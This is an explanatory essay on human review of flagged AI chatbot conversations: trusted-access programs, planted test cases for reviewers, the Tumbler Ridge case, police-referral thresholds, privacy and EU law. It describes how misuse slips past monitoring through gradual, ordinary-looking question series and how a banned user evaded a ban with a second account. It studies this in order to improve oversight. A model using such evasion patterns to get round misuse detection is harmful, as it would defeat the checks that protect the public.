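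More conversation history isn't always better, because strangers may share an account, as they did in one of Anthropic's biology cases. It would help to show reviewers any evidence of sharing before they start connecting messages.

Sometimes the company will hold no conversation history. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 2026, announces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which business customers keep their data in cloud storage they control. By default, the customer does any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with zero data retention, meaning Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations.

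A reviewer at a drug company could interpret conversations better than an outsider because they may know which projects are under way and can ask a chemist there what a question was about. But they also have more reason to clear a colleague, and if management is behind the misuse, the reviewer works for management. Anthropic says that the system still lets it detect and respond to misuse, so the customer's reviewer isn't the only protection.

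### Planting test cases

Airports can measure how much their screeners miss with a technique called threat image projection. Software in an X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener reports it or lets the bag through, the machine then shows that the weapon was artificial. This gives each screener a hit rate and regular feedback.

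An AI company could add invented conversations to its reviewers' queues. Some would contain gradual information-gathering and others would only resemble it, so the company could measure both missed cases and false alarms. Reviewers who otherwise hear about their mistakes mainly through appeals would also learn which of these conversations they had wrongly cleared.

Measuring one reviewer's hit rate precisely would take the company months. A reviewer who reads 96 cases a day, with one planted series in every 50, sees about two planted series a day, or about 20 in ten working days. If they caught 12 of those 20, the best estimate of their hit rate would be 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. Narrowing that range to between 53% and 67% takes about 200 planted series, or roughly five months. Pooling the results of 50 reviewers would give the same precision in two or three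 days, but only for the team as a whole, and the company would know very little about any one reviewer.

Planting one series in every 50 would also roughly triple the share of concerning cases in the queue, from 0.9% to nearly 3%. That might keep reviewers more alert, but in search experiments only one such method raised hits, and it also raised false alarms.

Reviewers may learn to recognise invented cases, especially if the same few people write them. The cases also cover only the patterns their writers thought of. A realistic test about virology would contain some of the knowledge the company is trying to protect, so specialists would have to leave out the important details or guard the test set closely.

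TSA was already using projected images when its screeners missed 95% of the forbidden items in undercover tests. A good score on projected images evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on items people have deliberately hidden. GAO also found in 2016 that TSA's data from the projected images was incomplete, so the agency wasn't making full use of them.

Planting cases in a reviewer's queue tests only whether the reviewer recognises them. To test the rest of the process, staff would have to hold the conversations from ordinary-looking accounts, then check whether a classifier flagged them and whether anyone read the flag. The test of DNA providers worked this way, and a similar test is probably the most informative one an AI company could run.

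### Checking the user instead of the questions

Even a virologist may have to guess at a user's intent from a transcript. Trusted access replaces part of that guess with a check on who the user is and where they work.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program uses Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but it passes life sciences research questions to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Scientists vetted by Anthropic can ask Mythos 5.1 those questions, while its other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic worked with the US government to enrol the first participants. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, but Anthropic planned to extend access to others in the US and abroad.

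In a separate account of its safeguards, Anthropic writes that it manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how it protects information. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a parallel scheme for security professionals, with three tiers so that a team can apply for the level of access its work needs.

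OpenAI's requirements for biologists are more detailed. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. The terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person responsible for overseeing access. The customer must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours and pay certain costs if a breach of the terms harms a third party. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund.

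OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still block material associated with weapons, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse after approving an institution.

These checks lower the odds that a user is dangerous before anyone reads a question. Suppose 1,000 people ask similar questions about a dangerous virus and one of them means harm. If the checks approve 80% of the honest researchers and have a 5% chance of approving the dangerous person, the odds of a dangerous person among approved users fall to about 1 in 16,000. A reviewer can then reasonably read their questions with much less suspicion.

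But about 200 honest researchers still lack approval, and the dangerous person probably does too. The chance that any one person in this group is dangerous has risen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 211. A researcher who couldn't get approval now looks nearly five times as suspicious as before, without having done anything differently.

Some scientists are probably more likely to be left out than others. A large drug company already has a lawyer to read the indemnity clause and someone to monitor insider threats, but a small laboratory or an independent scientist may have neither. Scientists outside the United States could not yet use Anthropic's scheme in September. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work.

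Both companies have moved to widen access. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) says that since 11 September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply to use GPT-Rosalind, the company's life sciences model. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for eligible academic laboratories. Sponsored access helps with the cost but does less for people who have no institution to vouch for them.

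An institution can also vouch for the wrong person. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish whether he was responsible. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed any check on identity and employer. OpenAI demands insider-threat controls to address this danger, but it relies on the customer to carry them out. Such reliance can fail, as Anthropic learned when it found that many vendors' checks on its contractors had been too weak.

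Trusted access therefore removes many hard cases from reviewers' work, most of them involving honest users. Reviewers still need to look for approved users who behave strangely and for people using someone else's approved account.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Recognising a dangerous user prevents harm only if the company also responds well. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. Police found her dead inside the school from an apparently self-inflicted wound. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the attack also injured 27 people.

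OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company identified the account in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities." In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI explained that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They decided that she had broken the rules, but did not refer her to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold.

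The software had flagged the account. About a dozen employees then debated what to do about her posts, and some saw signs of real-world violence, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Standard summarised.

The published wording of the threshold is inconsistent. OpenAI used the phrase "credible or imminent plan" in a statement quoted by The Standard, but wrote "credible and imminent" in its letter to Solomon. A detailed plan to attack a school next year could be credible without being imminent, so it would meet only the first version. Reviewers under pressure would need to know which version applied.

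She got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, Lethbridge News Now (2026) reported. Even a correct decision by a reviewer can achieve little if the company can't enforce it.

Headlines such as The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* invite hindsight bias, and the public can't compare the suspect's messages with those of other users OpenAI banned the same month who never hurt anybody. Nobody can know, either, whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack.

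These reports contain no sign that she gathered technical knowledge gradually. The case is evidence about what happens after reviewers recognize a possible threat. They would probably handle a gradual series worse at that stage, because five mild questions about toxins mention no target or date and give them less to discuss than writing about violence does.

### When to call the police

After a meeting in Ottawa that disappointed Canadian ministers, OpenAI wrote to Solomon about changes to its rules. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement had spent several months helping the company refine its criteria for a referral. OpenAI's April 2026 account describes the criteria as flexible enough to allow for a user who never mentions the target, means and timing of an attack but may still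 pose an imminent and credible risk.

OpenAI also told Solomon that it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it discovered the account now. That is weak support for the new criteria, since everyone involved knew the outcome. A blind test on old cases would be more convincing. Solomon said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and report any that met the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson, when asked about this, did not specifically confirm it.

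The Canadian government also wanted outside expertise. CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa, notes that Solomon reportedly discussed a plan with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for Canadian experts to assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told. Such experts could bring local knowledge that a team in San Francisco lacks, but more people would then be reading private conversations.

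OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). The figure partly fulfils the company's promise, in a letter quoted by Global News, to be more transparent about police reports. But it doesn't show how many cases reviewers considered or how many of the people referred meant any harm. Without those numbers, readers can't tell whether OpenAI refers too many people or too few.

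Prosecutors think AI companies still do too little. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that 21 American prosecuting attorneys wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others on 3 December 2026. The prosecutors want companies to have people review high-risk conversations involving firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They complained that OpenAI has no policy requiring it to alert law enforcement when users indicate a plan to harm others.

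A mandatory reporting rule would settle debates like the one in June 2025, but only once a reviewer had recognised a plan. It would do little in cases where the plan is spread across a series of ordinary-looking questions, and it could encourage companies to report doubtful cases to protect themselves. A crisis team is useful because it gives reviewers an option between staying silent and contacting the police.

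OpenAI has added some milder responses. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone shows signs of fixating on violence, and the company may pause the account if this happens several times. It also notifies parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence. For gradual information-gathering, the equivalent would be to withhold further technical detail while a specialist reviews the case, which would delay a legitimate user, such as a student, by an afternoon.

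### Privacy and people with innocent reasons to ask

Most people whose conversations reviewers read have done nothing wrong. In the invented queue of 10,090 flags, specialists who read everything would keep about 77 concerning conversations and 500 harmless ones. If the company reported them all, about 87% of the people the police contacted would be harmless.

With a stricter threshold, the same specialists would report fewer harmless people but miss more of the concerning users. To report only 10 harmless people, they would have to let their hit rate fall from 85% to about 34%, which means reporting 31 of the 90 concerning users. It therefore makes sense to demand much stronger evidence for calling the police than for asking a second reader to look.

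Mistaken reports can do lasting damage even after the police recognise the mistake. In 2022, the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin because a doctor needed to see an infection. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Google said that medical experts had trained its reviewers to look for rashes and similar problems, but that the reviewers were not medical experts and did not consult one on each case. A doctor might have understood the pictures at once, but the reviewers' lack of expertise led to a false accusation rather than a missed case of abuse.

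Human review may also discourage people from asking legitimate questions. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance became public. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, but readers with nothing to hide plausibly avoided the articles. A nurse might similarly avoid asking a chatbot which household chemicals are dangerous together, and would then be less able to warn others.

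Most measures that help reviewers find a gradual series of questions also intrude further on users' privacy. To connect a question asked in March with one asked in June, the company has to keep both. If it sends every virology conversation to a virologist for review, virologists who use the assistant will have their own conversations read most closely. The company can reduce the harm by deleting histories on a fixed schedule, hiding names until a reviewer needs them, and recording who opened what, but each of these safeguards also takes away something a reviewer might have used.

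Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, wants companies to be more open about their safety practices instead of reporting more users to the police. Outsiders could then judge the companies' thresholds without anyone else having to read a conversation. But this openness would not have helped the reviewers in June 2025 decide what to do about the account they were reviewing, so a company would still need a rule for the rare case in which it does call the police.

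### What the law requires of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal rule on human oversight. It requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and override it. They should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

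That standard would be useful for people reviewing toxicology flags, but it very likely doesn't apply to them. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, border control and some police work. A company's own search for misuse of its chatbot isn't on the list. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

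Article 4, as the EU adopted it in 2024, applies more widely. It requires companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about AI. A reviewer who understands how a classifier goes wrong could meet that requirement without knowing anything about viruses.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect a person, as a ban might. European regulators have advised that a human check counts only if it is meaningful and the person doing it has the authority and competence to change the decision. Arguably, a reviewer who can't follow a conversation about chemistry isn't competent to overturn a flag on it. But that argument would protect users from wrongful bans without giving anyone a right to a reviewer who notices what the classifier missed.

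The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires companies to describe the training they give their moderators and to estimate the error rate of their automated tools, but not of the people who check those tools. Article 18 requires services that store users' content to inform the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If it covers stored chatbot conversations, a company facing a case like Tumbler Ridge in Europe might have less room to debate whether to report it. But the duty begins only when the company becomes aware of such information, and a reviewer who doesn't understand a series of questions doesn't make the company aware of what they suggest.

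Canada had no equivalent rule when the Tumbler Ridge case became public. CIPPIC argues that proposals to restrict access to chatbots wouldn't fill that gap, because they don't specify what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. Solomon was wary of legislating in a hurry and said in April that "hard cases make bad laws," according to Lethbridge News Now.
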